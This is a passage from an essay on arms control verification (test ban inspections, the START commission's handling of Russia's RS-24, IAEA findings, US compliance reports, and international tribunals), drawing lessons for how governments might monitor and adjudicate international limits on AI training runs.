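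In the 1963 test ban talks, Moscow offered three inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have visited some of the suspicious events. Both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept. Daley points out that neither came from a technical expert.

In an invented example, seismometers leave 50 unexplained events a year, five of them secret tests, and inspectors choose events at random and recognise any test they visit. Three inspections would catch at least one test 28 per cent of the time, and seven would do so 55 per cent of the time. If better seismology cut the unexplained events to 20, still including all five tests, three inspections would catch at least one 60 per cent of the time, slightly more often than seven would have before. Seismologists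 could have supplied figures like these, but their science could not have settled whether a 60 per cent chance of catching a cheat was good enough, or whether four more visits were worth the added risk of spying.

Daley, summarizing Nancy Gallagher's history of the politics of nuclear verification, writes that technical evidence limits the range of plausible positions, but political actors decide how much of the remaining risk is tolerable. Sometimes they also exploit real uncertainty. Opponents of a complete test ban could assume that a cheat would easily find suitable rock, dig a cavity large enough to muffle an explosion, and contain the debris. They could then treat any remaining chance of success as a reason to reject the ban. Supporters could stress how difficult all this would be and what would happen to a government that got caught. Scientists could test some of these claims, but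 their results would not have determined how much risk was acceptable.

Daley expects the same contest over any limit on AI training. Governments would have to decide the smallest undeclared training run that monitors must be able to detect, how likely detection must be, and how soon it must happen. He proposes testing the monitoring against methods of evasion that both sides agreed on beforehand, with independent replication and stated margins of error. This would make it harder for opponents to raise a new hypothetical method of evasion whenever agreement was near. An international Group of Scientific Experts did comparable work for the nuclear test ban before negotiators had a treaty, but the work took two decades.

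### Who says what the rule means

Under most of the US-Soviet and US-Russian treaties, the parties discuss disputed wording in a consultative commission made up of their own representatives. The commissions meet in secret and can discuss classified information. Ifft considers them generally effective, although neither party can outvote the other. By 2005 the START commission had issued more than 100 agreements and joint statements.

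Some of these disputes are about a single word. The limited test ban that followed the failed talks of 1963 forbids underground tests that spread radioactive "debris" beyond the testing state's borders. The Russian text, which is equally authentic, uses *osadki*, a word closer to "fallout". A trace of radioactive gas drifting over a border might count as debris but not as fallout. Ifft writes that the difference led to disputes over whether the Soviet Union had broken the treaty.

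START's commission handled a much larger problem in 2007, when Russia tested its single-warhead Topol-M missile with several warheads. START did not allow this for an existing type, but Russia declared the multiple-warhead version a new type, the RS-24. Russia's older multiple-warhead missiles were ageing, and the Topol-M was the only long-range land-based missile it still produced. Replacing the old missiles with single-warhead Topol-Ms would have sharply reduced the number of warheads on Russia's land-based force.

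According to the Federation of American Scientists, the only significant change was to the "bus", which carries and releases the warheads. The RS-24 had none of the functionally related observable differences that inspectors would normally have used to recognise a new type. An inspector looking at a closed launch container could not have told which missile was inside.

Russia declared a new type, and Washington apparently made a political decision not to treat it as a compliance issue. The two governments never exchanged formal accusations and denials. Podvig and Woolf write that, by all indications, both knew the missile could count as a violation. The commission's solution, in a statement of 5 December 2007, was the red box on the RS-24's container and the markings on its launcher, which let inspectors count the two types separately.

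Washington did not object to Russia's RS-24 missile, although Podvig and Woolf note that it was arguably a militarily significant violation because it let Russia deploy hundreds of warheads that it could not otherwise have deployed. Washington had spent much of the 1980s pursuing a complaint about a radar of far less military significance, so military significance did not decide whether it objected. A commission can settle a disputed meaning within months when both governments want to avoid a quarrel, though the settlement may owe more to politics than to the text. It can do little when they do not want to settle. Washington raised its concerns about Russia's 9M729 missile in 2013, but the INF Treaty's commission did not formally meet to discuss the details until late 2016.

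On the IAEA's Board of Governors, a group of governments judges collectively, and the accused state has no veto. This helps small countries most. Ifft asks how a state like Bolivia could form its own view of technical claims about Iran. He also thinks most of the world has trusted respected international bodies' conclusions more than any single country's since the 2003 invasion of Iraq turned up no weapons of mass destruction.

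The board's authority is limited, however. It can find that a state has broken its safeguards agreement, but it has no jurisdiction over the rest of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Its findings do not bind states the way Security Council decisions do. In 2003 it reported North Korea's non-compliance to the Security Council and the General Assembly, and when Ifft wrote about two years later, neither had acted. The board also depends partly on national intelligence agencies, which may withhold what they know to protect their sources. A bilateral commission has the same problem, but there a government would reveal a secret to one rival rather than dozens of countries.

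### Deciding whether to accuse

The State Department publishes American findings on other countries' compliance in an annual report to Congress. According to a 2009 article in The Foreign Service Journal, the United States was the only country that formally assessed others' compliance in this way, and it probably would not have done so if Congress had not required it.

The April 2025 edition, which covers events in 2024, separates legal obligations from political promises and settled conclusions from suspicions.

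| What the United States has decided | Legally binding agreement | Political commitment |
|---|---|---|
| The state broke it | "Violation" or "non-compliance" | "Non-adherence" |
| The state may have broken it, but doubt remains | "Compliance concern" | "Adherence concern" |

The U.S. Department of State finds that North Korea is violating its IAEA safeguards obligations and not adhering to political commitments such as the joint statement from the 2018 Singapore summit. It finds that the evidence does not support a conclusion that Burma violated the NPT in 2024, but the United States remains concerned about Burma's lack of openness over past nuclear work.

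A "concern" can rest on factual or legal uncertainty, and the label does not show which. This is a weakness because a government that doubts the facts should look for more evidence, while one that is unsure about the text should discuss it with the other party. Older reports used additional levels of certainty, and the Foreign Service Journal's article mentions findings of a "likely violation" and a "highly probable violation" where the data or the obligations were unclear.

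The State Department's report makes no findings solely about future compliance, so a government that might later decide to break a treaty may attract close attention but no finding. The 1996 nuclear test ban treats preparations similarly. Ifft writes that its negotiators explicitly agreed to prohibit only the explosion, and that even clear evidence of apparent preparations is not a legitimate ground for requesting an on-site inspection.

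How sure a government should be before it accuses depends on what each mistake would cost. If a correct accusation and a justified silence both cost nothing, accusing is the better choice when:

**probability of a violation × cost of missing it > probability of compliance × cost of a false accusation**

Suppose a government is 80 per cent sure that a rival carried out an act and thinks there is an even chance that the treaty forbids it. The probability of a violation is then 40 per cent. If missing a violation would do 70 units of harm and a false accusation would do 30, the expected harm is 28 from silence and 18 from accusing, so the government should accuse. If it were certain that the act occurred, the probability of a violation would rise to 50 per cent and it should still accuse. But if the suspected breach were minor and missing it would do only 10 units of harm, the expected harm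 from silence with the original evidence would be 4, and the government should stay silent.

The government could also make a private inquiry before deciding whether to accuse. Suppose the inquiry causes a loss of 5 units through delay and exposed intelligence, and settles the matter half the time. If missing a violation would mean a loss of 70, a government whose inquiry fails is back where it started and accuses, at an expected loss of 18. The total expected loss from inquiring first is therefore 5 plus half of 18, or 14, which is less than the 18 from accusing at once.

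The harms are much harder to estimate than this example suggests, partly because they depend on what the accuser does next. According to RFE/RL's *New START*, Christopher Yeaw, who presented the American evidence on the 2020 Lop Nor event, also said the United States would not keep to a strict zero-yield standard if others did not. If the accusation against China is wrong, the harm it does could include a return to American testing.

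An accusation can also make it harder to end the conduct in question. Ifft suggests borrowing from civil lawsuits, in which a party sometimes agrees to stop doing something without admitting guilt. The Obama administration apparently wanted Russia to admit that the 9M729 was a violation, even an inadvertent one, before discussing how to correct it. Russia's leaders were unwilling to admit this. A settlement without an admission might have failed too, since Russia had doubts about the INF Treaty itself, but it would have required less of them.

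Responses can also be partial. After Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, the United States withheld data, most notifications and missile test signals, and stopped facilitating Russian inspections. It kept to the treaty's limits on weapons and said it would reverse its countermeasures if Russia returned to compliance. A partial response is easier to undo if the accusation turns out to be wrong, although in this case Russia had announced the suspension itself.

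### Would a standing adjudicator remove the doubt?

The dispute over that suspension was almost purely legal. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026), the State Department called the suspension "legally invalid". Both governments knew what Russia had stopped doing, but no satellite could show whether the treaty allowed it to stop. A court could have ruled on that question, but even a standing adjudicator with authority to interpret the treaty might not remove all ambiguity about its rules.

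An adjudicator would remove some of the doubt. Once a tribunal had ruled that a radar 150 kilometres inside a border was not on the "periphery", both governments would know how to treat the next radar at that distance. They would still have to guess about one at 100 kilometres, or one on an offshore island, until somebody brought a case. An adjudicator is most useful where similar disputes keep recurring, because each ruling then settles many later questions, and less useful for a new kind of weapon or a new way of training an AI model.

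States must also consent to an adjudicator, and powerful ones seldom want to. Ifft reports that the United States generally maintained that international organisations should not judge compliance, and that it welcomed their work when the findings supported American conclusions and belittled it when they did not. Some treaties go further than the bilateral ones, such as the Chemical Weapons Convention, which explicitly mentions taking disputes to the International Court of Justice. A government might accept a tribunal for disputes over narrow technical terms but refuse one for anything that could restrict its main weapons.

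Possible bias gives governments another reason to refuse an outside panel, but it is also a problem now, when governments judge their own compliance. In the 2025 report, the State Department found the United States in compliance with all of its obligations. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department’s Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* criticised the 2020 edition for offering little evidence. An outside panel would not be judging its own government, but its members would still come from countries with allies and interests. *Assessing Compliance with Arms Control Treaties* (2007), from a group of experts who met at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, lists political considerations and allies on the Security Council among the things that complicate a judgment of non-compliance. If the losing side thinks the panel is biased, the dispute may continue even after a ruling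 settles the legal question.

Delay is a more serious problem for AI than for large radars. International bodies tend to be slow, and some decide by consensus. A tribunal that took a year to decide whether an unfinished radar broke a treaty might still rule before anyone switched it on, but a large AI site could finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about a month. An AI tribunal would therefore need the power to order a pause while it considered the case, and a mistaken pause could be expensive for the developer.

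A tribunal could settle what a treaty means without being able to make anyone obey it, so weak enforcement is a poorer objection to the claim about ambiguity. North Korea rejected Security Council resolutions that plainly covered its rocket, but its refusal did not make them less clear. Governments could still use a tribunal's ruling to justify sanctions or to reassure allies that an accusation was sound. However, they may see little point in giving up control over interpretation if a rival can ignore the result.

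The red box also shows that a firm ruling could leave both parties worse off. A court applying START's text might well have ruled that the RS-24 was an illegal Topol-M. Russia would then have had to either give up a missile it was determined to build or openly defy the treaty. The commission could change what the parties required of each other, which a court normally cannot do. As a result, Russia kept hundreds of extra warheads, which an American critic could reasonably consider too great a concession.

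Daley's proposed agreement between the United States and China would set up something between a commission and a tribunal for AI. A jointly governed technical secretariat would receive narrowly specified records of chip use, compare them with chip inventories and ask for access to a site if the evidence suggested a breach. The parties would agree beforehand on what counted as a significant breach and what would follow, such as closer inspection or the loss of access to each other's markets. The agreement would also include a rapid procedure for challenges during training.

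Agreeing on breaches and consequences in advance would make the secretariat's job somewhat easier, since it could apply a list instead of interpreting a broad standard during a crisis. But it would still have to judge cases outside the list, and two rivals would govern it jointly. If each had a veto, the secretariat would be little better than a consultative commission at settling those cases. If neither did, each government would have to accept that the other and some third party could rule against it on what might be its most important technology. Daley leaves open who both sides would trust to judge ambiguous evidence.
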